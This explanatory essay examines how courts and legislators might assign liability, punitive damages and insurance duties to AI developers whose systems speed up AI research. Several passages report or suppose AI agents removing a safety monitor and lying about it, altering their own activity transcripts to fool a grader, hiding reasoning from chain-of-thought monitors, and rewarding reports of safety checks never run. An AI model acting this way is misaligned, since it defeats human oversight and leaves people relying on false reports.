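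In court, the attribution would be easier to attack than the 1.9 figure. METR's evidence included interviews and informal polls in which staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's lawyers would certainly quote METR (2026), which had criticised Anthropic six months earlier for relying on a staff survey in a report on the risks of automated research. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited METR's own research showing that such answers are badly calibrated.

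The amount of code is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

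A plaintiff also cannot assume that what is true of one company is true of another. OpenAI's progress accelerated steeply in 2026 too, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

Some companies have said in advance how much acceleration would worry them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks it "has already been crossed". OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set its highest level at fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A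 company working 1.9 times as fast as before could therefore have passed Anthropic's threshold but still be far below OpenAI's.

Plaintiffs would treat a threshold as the company's own admission of what is dangerous. American courts generally let jurors hear about a defendant's internal rules but do not treat breaking them as proof of negligence. The company would answer that the threshold was meant to prompt it to add safeguards, and that it had added them. Companies write these thresholds and can revise them, so if juries punished companies for crossing strict ones, companies would probably make the next versions vaguer.

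### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that would be the same for every company. A language model learns during pretraining to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

and its perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.76 means a perplexity of about 2.1, so the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

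In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's figures and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. On text from OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7.

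Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Current monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and he suggested that the milestone could be developing a successor to them. He did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

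thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set. The two companies' scores are comparable because OpenAI shared the test set and both divide text into tokens in the same way. Other developers divide text differently, so their scores would need adjusting before they could be compared.

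Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's reply on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own losses and called the measure an excellent research tool but inadequate as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results and teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

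| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that a developer could easily game a limit on loss by stopping pretraining just short of it and making up the difference with more reinforcement learning. He thought this might make models less safe, because badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores or pursue goals nobody intended. He would instead combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based in the companies.

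Kaplan is right about the limit, and his objection would also apply to a statute that imposed extra liability once a model's loss fell below a set level. Loss is more useful as evidence after an accident. A loss curve that a company recorded for its own research, before anyone thought of suing, is unlikely to have been gamed. A sudden steep fall in that curve would support a claim that progress had sped up, but it would not show whether AI or humans caused the speedup.

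Computing power is a poor substitute for evidence that a system was improving itself. The ARCH Act uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to decide which developers it covers, but IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many took far less.

### Whether people could still stop it

A company's conduct in an emergency is better evidence on this question than a benchmark. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. That is good evidence that people were still in charge. But OpenAI acted after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, and a plaintiff would argue that being able to stop an agent is of little use if the company notices too late.

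Stopping one model may not stop the research. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

The Indian Express reports that METR found human researchers at Anthropic were still in control of the development process, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of the research AI does, how well they oversee their agents' actions, and how they allocate computing power.

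Monitoring records are weaker evidence of control than they appear if the agents can influence them. Kaplan accepts that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and says that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contains when told to. In October, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. A clean log would therefore prove control only if the agents could neither edit it nor keep their plans out of it.

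### Whether self-improvement caused the harm

An accident at a company that is using AI to improve AI may have nothing to do with that use. Hanson counts a condition only if it contributed to the harm, and tort law likewise requires the plaintiff to connect the defendant's conduct to the injury. American courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without that conduct.

Suppose a company's AI agents write most of the code that trains its next model. One of them rewrites the program that scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning, and makes a mistake. The program now rewards the model for reporting that a safety check succeeded, even if the model never ran the check. The company sells the model to a chemical plant, which uses it to test valves. The model reports a test it did not run, the valve fails, and workers suffer $10 million in injuries.

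If the records show that an agent wrote the faulty lines, self-improvement contributed to the accident. If a human engineer wrote the scoring program and agents wrote everything else, the company was using AI to improve AI almost as heavily, but self-improvement did not contribute to the valve's failure. If three of Hanson's other conditions were met, with M at $1 million and F at 3, the company would owe $891 million in the first case and $297 million in the second, a difference of $594 million that depends on who wrote a few lines of code.

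Even if an agent wrote the changes, the company would have other arguments. It might say that one system had improved another, so nothing had improved itself. A statute could prevent that argument by including successors in its definition. The company might also say that human engineers make the same mistake. The workers' best answer would be that if agents were making 500 changes a day and the staff had time to read 20, a slower process run by people would probably have caught the error. The workers would need evidence that ordinary review does catch errors of this kind.

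Courts also limit liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky. Someone who hands a loaded gun to a child is liable if the child shoots somebody, but usually not if the child drops it on somebody's foot. A careless mistake in a scoring program is arguably closer to the dropped gun, because any software can contain one and it is little evidence that the company was losing control. The case would be different if the agent had deliberately changed the program so that its successor would pass tests it should fail, and had then hidden the change.

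Company-wide statistics, such as METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, do not show who wrote a particular file. If agents wrote 90% of a company's code, they may well have written the faulty part, but courts are reluctant to decide a case on a proportion alone. Software teams normally record who submitted each line, but that record is misleading when an engineer submits an agent's work under their own name.

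### Getting hold of the evidence

Victims can't collect this evidence themselves, because the code histories, training logs and monitoring alerts all belong to the defendant. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

In an American lawsuit, the plaintiff can get evidence from the developer through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let its witnesses be questioned under oath. The plaintiff first has to describe a plausible case, and usually has to survive a motion to dismiss it. Figures that companies publish voluntarily, such as OpenAI's 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, help at that stage by making it plausible that agents did the work.

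The company would then object that the records are trade secrets. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that would help its rivals move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

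That is a reasonable argument against publication, but a weaker one against showing the records to a court. Judges often let lawyers and expert witnesses see trade secrets on condition that they keep them confidential. Finding experts might be harder, since many of the people who understand how a leading lab trains its models work for that lab or for a rival.

Records may also be missing. American companies generally have to preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In federal court, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that never logged its AI agents' work, or that routinely deleted the logs every month, would usually avoid that presumption.

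The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would fill this gap with its six-year rule for test results and logs. The European product liability directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant refuses an order to disclose evidence. It also allows a presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. Such presumptions are better suited to compensation than to Hanson's formula. If F were 3 and a court presumed four conditions because logs were missing, it would multiply the damages by 81, and a small firm that kept careless records might pay more than a large one that had nearly lost control of its systems.

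Records can be wrong as well as missing. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the agents in the Hugging Face incident modified the transcripts of their own activities to trick an automated grader. A rule that requires companies to keep logs would therefore need to include copies that the agents cannot alter.

Compulsory reports would be another source of evidence, and OpenAI itself says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The usefulness of these reports would depend on the evidence in them. METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it relied substantially on non-public evidence.

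Statements to investors may be more reliable, because a false one in a share prospectus can itself lead to a lawsuit. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* applies this reasoning to Anthropic's claim that it delayed training its next model. The article doubts much of what the company says about the delay, but because the prospectus mentioned it, accepts that there was some delay.

Evaluators who work inside the companies could be better witnesses than any document. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These terms govern what evaluators publish, but a private promise of confidentiality does not normally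 excuse someone from a court order to testify, so a plaintiff might learn from an evaluator what the public report left out.

The other side would question the evaluator's independence. The American Conservative, which is hostile to Anthropic's proposals, points out that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that organisation now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. In the month Anthropic was due to go public, METR published a finding that the company had roughly doubled its pace, which is some evidence that METR is independent.

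Companies let these evaluators in voluntarily, and a company might restrict their access or end the arrangement if they kept testifying against it. Legislators could prevent that by making access compulsory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for permanent embedded evaluators at every leading American lab, under a formal arrangement with the government.

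## Constitutional and common-law limits on very large awards

If a jury applied Hanson's formula and awarded $72 billion for an AI accident that did $10 million of harm, an American judge today would probably cut the punitive part to less than $100 million, and might strike it out. Under state common law, punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. Even when a plaintiff proves one of these, the federal Constitution limits the amount.

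### Proving recklessness

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) describes the usual American rule that punitive damages are for outrageous conduct, such as gross negligence, reckless indifference to others' rights, or worse. In the AXRP interview, Weil explains gross negligence as conduct that even a normal unreasonable person would avoid.

This threshold fits badly with strict liability. Victims could win their $10 million without proving fault, but they would have to prove recklessness to get the other 99.9% of the $72 billion.

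Calandrillo (2012) argues, as Polinsky and Shavell did, that the threshold has no economic justification. Weil agrees, but suggests that judges have not been persuaded because many people think punitive damages express society's disapproval, and it seems wrong to disapprove of a company that was careful.

The plaintiff also has to show recklessness by someone whose conduct can make the company liable for punitive damages. In *Exxon*, a tanker hit a reef after its captain left the bridge before a difficult turn. His superiors knew about his history of alcohol abuse. The justices split equally on whether the company should pay punitive damages for a manager's recklessness. A California statute settles the question for that state's courts. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and has to connect that misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent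 of the company.

The OpenAI staff who let the test continue after the June alarm may have been too junior to meet that requirement. Managers are more likely to have taken part in the decision to resume testing in July. Deception by the AI would not count, because a model is not an officer of the company.

### Developers that publish their own risk estimates

Some AI companies warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe and build it anyway. To decide whether that is reckless, a court would ask whether the company knew of a serious risk and whether going ahead was grossly unreasonable.

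A published estimate would be strong evidence of knowledge. Weil makes a similar point about whether a court would find the harm foreseeable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked openly about misaligned AI, so he could hardly claim that he did not foresee the harm.

It would be harder to prove that going ahead was grossly unreasonable. Suppose a company releases a model after publishing an estimate that it has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths. Carmakers expect far more deaths in their cars, but they are not generally considered reckless for selling them, because cars are useful and the makers take precautions. The AI company would argue that its model is useful too and that it also took precautions, and would offer the estimate as evidence of how carefully it had studied the risk.

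The plaintiff's case would be much stronger if the company had turned down a cheap safeguard. If it had rejected its engineers' proposal for a delay that would cost $50 million and halve the risk, it would have refused to save 50 expected lives at $1 million each. A jury could well call that conscious disregard for safety.

A general warning about AI is much less damaging evidence than a risk estimate for the particular model that hurt the plaintiff. An executive who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity may mean the risk from the whole industry over several decades. Because of this difference, a company's lawyers may advise it not to write down estimates for individual models.

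### When harm that never happened counts

The Supreme Court has held that the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause bars states from imposing "grossly excessive" punitive damages. Hanson and Weil's best precedent is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Court took account of harm that had not happened. An oil company had used a worthless deed to try to take back royalties it had promised to a smaller firm. The smaller firm lost only the $19,000 it spent defending itself in court, but the jury added $10 million in punitive damages and the Court upheld the award.

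Three justices reasoned that the scheme could have cost the smaller firm millions if it had worked. They quoted a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. The state court would have let a jury award thousands of dollars against him. The $72 billion award is about 7,200 times the harm. At that ratio, the gunman would pay $72,000, which does not sound absurd.

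But the oil company had acted in bad faith. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result but not the three justices' reasoning, relied on the company's malice. The threatened harm was also what would have happened if the company's plan had succeeded, not a remote possibility.

Three years later, in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of an Alabama doctor who had discovered that BMW repainted his new car before selling it to him. The jury found that this had cost him $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court reduced to $2 million. The Supreme Court said $2 million was still far too much. It told judges to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, how the award compared with the actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law set for similar conduct. It also reinterpreted the oil case as one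 in which the award was no more than about ten times the potential harm.

That reading could help Weil a good deal. In his clinical trial example, the punitive damages are $2 billion for $10 million of actual harm, a ratio of 200 to one. If a court accepted the $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm as potential harm, the ratio would be one to one. Hanson's $72 billion would be within a ratio of ten to one if the potential harm were at least $7.2 billion.

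The BMW decision also requires a state's penalties to serve its own residents and economy, not those of the whole country. Weil's example of an $81 billion risk counts deaths worldwide. California has about 0.5% of the world's people, so if the risk were the same everywhere, its residents' share would be about $400 million. A California court could answer that it was punishing conduct in California, where several of the leading developers are based, but this would be harder to argue in a state without them, such as Nebraska.

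### Single-digit ratios

The U.S. Supreme Court came closest to setting a numerical limit on punitive damages in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). An insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver who caused a fatal crash, and had assured him that his assets were safe. When he lost at trial, the insurer told him to put his house up for sale. He and his wife won $1 million in compensation for a year and a half of distress and $145 million in punitive damages. The Court struck down the punitive award. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when the compensation is substantial, the limit may be an equal amount.

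The Utah Supreme Court had defended the $145 million award partly by arguing that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. This is Polinsky and Shavell's argument for dividing the harm by the chance of being held liable. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the argument had little to do with the harm the couple suffered. Polinsky himself joined a brief urging the Court to overturn the award, so he evidently did not think his theory justified it.

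The earlier BMW decision left some room for higher ratios where an injury is hard to detect, or where a particularly egregious act causes only a small economic loss. A case in which an AI system hid a serious escape attempt and did $10,000 of damage might qualify. But under Hanson's formula, the system's owner would owe $6.6 billion, or 660,000 times the harm.

### Is danger to everyone danger to the plaintiff?

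In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a jury cannot punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer told jurors to think about how many other smokers had died. The Court also said that "potential harm" means harm the defendant might have caused the plaintiff.

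The jury may still consider the danger to the public when it judges how blameworthy the conduct was. *Philip Morris USA v. Williams*, a commentary on the decision, calls this distinction confusing and arguably contradictory. Jurors in an AI case could treat a risk to humanity as a reason to punish the developer more severely, but they could not, as Weil wants, add up the expected deaths and charge the developer for them.

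His supporters could try to distinguish the tobacco case. The other smokers had been hurt and could bring their own lawsuits, so the company risked paying twice and could not raise its defences against each of them. After a near miss, nobody else has been hurt, so nobody else will sue. But the Court also worried that a jury would have to speculate about strangers' injuries, and it would have to speculate even more about injuries that never happened.

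Plaintiffs could also argue that human extinction would have killed them too. Suppose the clinical trial system had a one in a million chance of causing extinction. At $10 million a life, the expected loss to the trial's 100 participants is $1,000, which would justify almost nothing. If the court instead counted what they would have lost had the catastrophe happened, as the justices did in the oil case, the potential harm would be $1 billion. Weil's $2 billion would then be only twice the potential harm, though Hanson's $72 billion would still be 72 times as much. But the Court's test refers to harm "likely to result" from the conduct, and a one in a million chance is not likely.

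### What would be left of $72 billion

The *Exxon* decision is the strictest of the five. The jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, an appeals court halved that, and the Supreme Court reduced it to $507.5 million, equal to the compensation. The Court chose that limit because studies of American verdicts showed that the typical punitive award is smaller than the compensation. The ruling interprets maritime law, not the Constitution, so state courts do not have to follow it. But the case resembles many possible AI accidents, in which a large company is reckless without intending harm.

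The table shows what each case's ratio would produce if the victims' losses were $10 million.

| Case | Punitive damages the Court reviewed | Multiple of compensation | Result | Same multiple of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO* | $10 million | 526 | Upheld | $5.3 billion |
| *BMW* | $2 million | 500 | Struck down | $5 billion |
| *State Farm* | $145 million | 145 | Struck down | $1.45 billion |
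| *Philip Morris* | $79.5 million | 97 | Sent back to the Oregon court | $970 million |
| *Exxon* | $2.5 billion | 4.9 | Cut to an equal amount | $49 million |

The tobacco award later survived because Oregon's highest court upheld it again on state-law grounds and the Supreme Court declined to rule on its size. Still, no multiple in the table is close to 7,200. Punitive damages would be $90 million if a judge allowed nine times the harm, and $10 million under the *Exxon* limit.

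Neither amount would be large enough for Hanson and Weil's purpose. In the earlier example, covering a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster required charging a $50 billion firm $20 billion for each near miss. With a 50% chance of a near miss, punitive damages of $90 million would cost the firm $45 million on average, less than half a percent of the $10 billion in expected harm. The $1 billion safeguard that halved both risks would save it only $22.5 million in punitive damages.

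These limits also undermine Weil's argument that juries' mistakes do no harm as long as the mistakes are unbiased. Judges reduce excessive punitive awards but almost never increase inadequate ones, so the average award ends up too low even if the juries were right on average.

### What legislators could change

A state legislature could abolish the recklessness threshold for AI cases, because statutes override common law. In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests that a statute might also answer part of the constitutional objection. One reason for the constitutional limits is that defendants deserve fair notice of how severe a penalty could be, and a formula with a published M and F would give them that notice. It would also address the Court's main complaint in *Exxon*, that large awards are unpredictable.

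Legislators could also set heavy fines for the same conduct. In the BMW case, the Court said judges should give substantial weight to legislators' views about suitable penalties, and Alabama's maximum fine for the conduct was only $2,000. A $1 billion award would look less extreme in a state where the fine could be just as large.

Notice would not remove every objection. In *State Farm*, the Court listed signs of blameworthy conduct, including physical harm, disregard for safety, repeated misconduct and deceit, and said that any punitive award is suspect if none of them is present. A careful developer whose AI system caused only financial loss might show none of these signs. Even if a state stopped requiring recklessness for punitive damages, the Constitution might still require something similar.

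A statute could avoid the term "punitive damages" and set damages at a fixed multiple of the victim's loss. Federal antitrust law already triples a victim's damages, and dozens of English statutes between 1275 and 1753 provided for double, treble or quadruple damages. Courts give legislators more freedom than they give juries. In 1919, the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty against a railway for overcharging a passenger 66 cents, about 114 times the loss. But in 1915, it had struck down penalties of $6,300 against a telephone company as arbitrary and oppressive.

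Awards under Hanson's formula would have a better chance of being upheld if F were much smaller. With F at 1.5 and M at $1 million, a company that met all eight conditions would owe $282 million for $10 million of harm. The punitive part would be about 27 times the harm, well below the railway's multiple, but it would cover only a tiny part of a risk worth billions.

Many states would also have to lift their existing caps. Virginia limits punitive damages to $350,000 per case. Texas would normally limit them to $20 million for a purely economic loss of $10 million. Nebraska does not allow them. California and New York have no general cap, and their rules matter more for AI than those of the other three states because many AI companies are there.

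### Sending the money to the state

Some states already divert punitive damages away from the victims, as Hanson suggests. Georgia, for example, takes 75% of them in product liability cases.

If the state takes a share, however, the company can invoke the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. In 1989, the Supreme Court held in *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco* that the ban does not cover punitive damages if the government neither brought the case nor receives part of the money. *Constitutional Tort Reform* notes that the justices left open whether due process limits punitive damages. The Court later held in the BMW case that it does. A law that gave the state most of an AI award might therefore have to satisfy both the ban on excessive fines and due process.

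The ban on excessive fines could still suit Hanson's purpose better. Courts ask whether a fine is grossly disproportionate to the gravity of the offence, not to one victim's loss. A state could argue that endangering millions of people is a very grave offence even if the accident did only $10 million of harm. The argument is untested for AI, and a company would reply that a careful developer had committed no grave offence.

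### Why somebody has to be hurt

No statute can let people sue for damages in federal court merely because they were once in danger. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which a credit-reporting company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not recover damages, because the company had never sent their misleading reports to any business, and the risk that it might do so was not enough.

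If somebody stopped an AI system that had come close to launching nuclear missiles, most of humanity would be in the same position as those 6,332 people. Hugging Face could sue over the break-in because it had to rebuild machines and hire specialists, but another company whose servers the agents might have attacked next could not sue.

State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, so a state could in principle let its residents sue over a near miss that did not harm them. Many state courts, however, impose similar requirements.

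### Outside the United States

Punitive damages are larger and more common in the United States than anywhere else, according to the *Exxon* opinion, as quoted in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Cuts Back Further on Punitive Damages*. Since 1964, English courts have restricted them to a few situations, including cases where the defendant calculated that its profit might well exceed the compensation it would owe. This might cover an AI company that released a system after calculating that lawsuits would cost less than a delay, though English awards are usually modest.

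German courts award only compensation. In 1992, Germany's highest civil court enforced the compensatory part of a Californian judgment but refused to enforce $400,000 in punitive damages. France's highest court does not rule out enforcing punitive damages, but in 2010 it refused to enforce an American award because the punitive damages, at $1.46 million, were slightly more than the compensation. A plaintiff with a $72 billion American judgment could therefore expect little help in collecting it from a company's assets in either country.

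China's Civil Code allows punitive damages when a company knowingly makes or sells a defective product that causes death or serious injury to health. This standard is closer to the American recklessness threshold than to strict liability.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes ordinary compensation easier to win for harm caused by products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and does not require victims to prove fault. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It also removes member states' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect.

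One provision especially relevant to self-improving AI requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A manufacturer could not escape liability just because the system had changed itself.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company like Hugging Face would have to rely on other laws. The directive also doesn't make manufacturers pay for risk. If a defective AI system injured 100 Europeans, causing $10 million of harm, its manufacturer would owe them $10 million, even if the accident had nearly become a catastrophe.

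## Insurance and other ways to make the money collectible

Even if American courts allowed awards as large as Hanson and Weil want, a company could pay only what it had. Hanson therefore proposes requiring AI companies at substantial risk of a lawsuit to carry liability insurance. An insurer would add its own money to the company's, and because it could lose that money, it would have a reason to find out how dangerous the company's systems are.

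### What an insurer adds

In the earlier example, a firm worth $50 billion, whose system has a 1% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, rejects a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the risk. Suppose the law makes it buy a policy that pays up to C once its own assets run out. An insurer that charges exactly what it expects to pay will ask for 1% of C, so

firm's expected cost = 1% × ($50 billion + C)

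With $10 billion of cover, the firm's expected cost is $0.6 billion, and the safeguard would save it $0.3 billion. The safeguard pays for itself only if C is at least $150 billion.

The firm also saves money only if the insurer notices the safeguard and lowers the premium. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) expects insurers to set premiums using a model's training compute, its safety evaluations and how widely the company deploys it, and to charge more when a system is hard to evaluate. Insurers would keep monitoring the company during the policy and could make cover conditional on repairs. Weil prefers this to proposals that would have developers choose and pay licensed auditors, who may win repeat business by being too lenient. An insurer that is too lenient has to pay the resulting claims.

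An insurer can also refuse to sell cover. In March 2026, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and shipowners then judged the passage too risky, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. If the law required companies to have insurance to train frontier models, a refusal could also stop an AI project.

The decision would then no longer rest only with people who believe in the project. Suppose a developer's managers put the chance of a $20 billion accident at one in 10,000, and the insurer puts it at one in 100. The managers expect an average loss of $2 million, but the insurer charges $200 million. The developer has to pay that premium or give the insurer evidence that the risk is lower.

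Nuclear power offers some evidence that insurers can be the better judges of risk. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also by Trout, a 1981 study of premiums found that insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. But the insurers had an advantage, because the government's report dated from 1975, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

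### How much cover a company could buy

Weil puts the limit of current policies at about $10 billion, and Trout thinks no company has more than $20 billion of cover in total. Those amounts are for established risks such as aviation. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of a specialist AI insurer told the newspaper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

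Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

These sums are small compared with the developers' valuations. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). OpenAI's latest private valuation target was $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). A $10 billion policy is less than 1% of either figure. In 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability might well bankrupt it. Anthropic could now pay that amount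 from the $119.5 billion it has just raised.

Victims cannot collect a developer's market value when that value is based on future profits. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing. If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic, its suppliers could claim alongside the victims for the broken contracts. Suppose $100 billion was left, the victims were owed $1 trillion, and the suppliers proved losses of $300 billion. If both groups had equal priority, the victims would get about $77 billion. Money from a liability policy normally goes to the victims and not to other creditors, so a dollar of cover is worth more to them than a dollar of market value.

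In his calculations, Weil assumes that $1 trillion is the most anyone could insure. A single payment of that size would use up nearly all the capital behind American property and liability insurance, including home and car policies, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

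### McCluskey's alternative to a pause

McCluskey proposed in 2023 that the most ambitious AI labs worldwide should have to insure against something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He presented this as a modest improvement on any pause or ban that governments were likely to adopt.

His main reason is that whoever has to pay for an accident will study the risk more carefully than politicians, officials or a standards committee drawn from the industry. He also thinks an insurance requirement is less likely than a ban to protect established companies, block a good technology permanently or be used in the culture wars.

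McCluskey expects liability to supply only about a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company could pay for the worst outcomes. This bothers him less than it might, because he isn't very worried that a leading lab will knowingly run a 5% risk of killing everyone. He worries more about an overconfident lab. He might see a 5% chance that its system kills everyone, while its insurer sees a 5% chance that the system starts a minor war. The insurer would not need to believe in the extinction risk to charge a very high premium.

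Assuming an international agreement, he gives the plan a 55% chance of working as a leaky ban, which would delay AI by one to five years but leave more of the work to reckless developers who avoided the rules. He gives a 20% chance that companies would press on regardless, 10% that only a handful of rich companies could afford to continue, and 5% that the requirement would become a permanent ban. He gives the remaining 10% to the outcome he hopes for, in which insurers at first ask more than $10 billion for a policy, then sell several for $3 billion each about 18 months later. He puts the chance of an important safety benefit at only 5%, which he considers worthwhile given the danger.

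Trout's rates suggest that those premiums are realistic. At 6% to 10%, $100 billion of cover would cost $6 billion to $10 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October 2026, so a $10 billion premium would take about an eighth of it. Finding someone to sell that much cover would be much harder than paying for it.

The insurance requirement would also achieve less with the largest developers now than when McCluskey proposed it. In the spring of 2023, investors valued OpenAI at a little under $30 billion, so $100 billion of cover would have more than quadrupled what victims could hope to collect. For the largest developers today, the main benefit would be the insurer's scrutiny.

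### A mutual owned by the developers

If ordinary insurers won't sell enough cover, the AI companies could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, who pay premiums into a common fund and get back any surplus. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

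*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes a mutual for frontier developers that would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool safety research. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Kvist co-founded, so both have a commercial interest in AI insurance.

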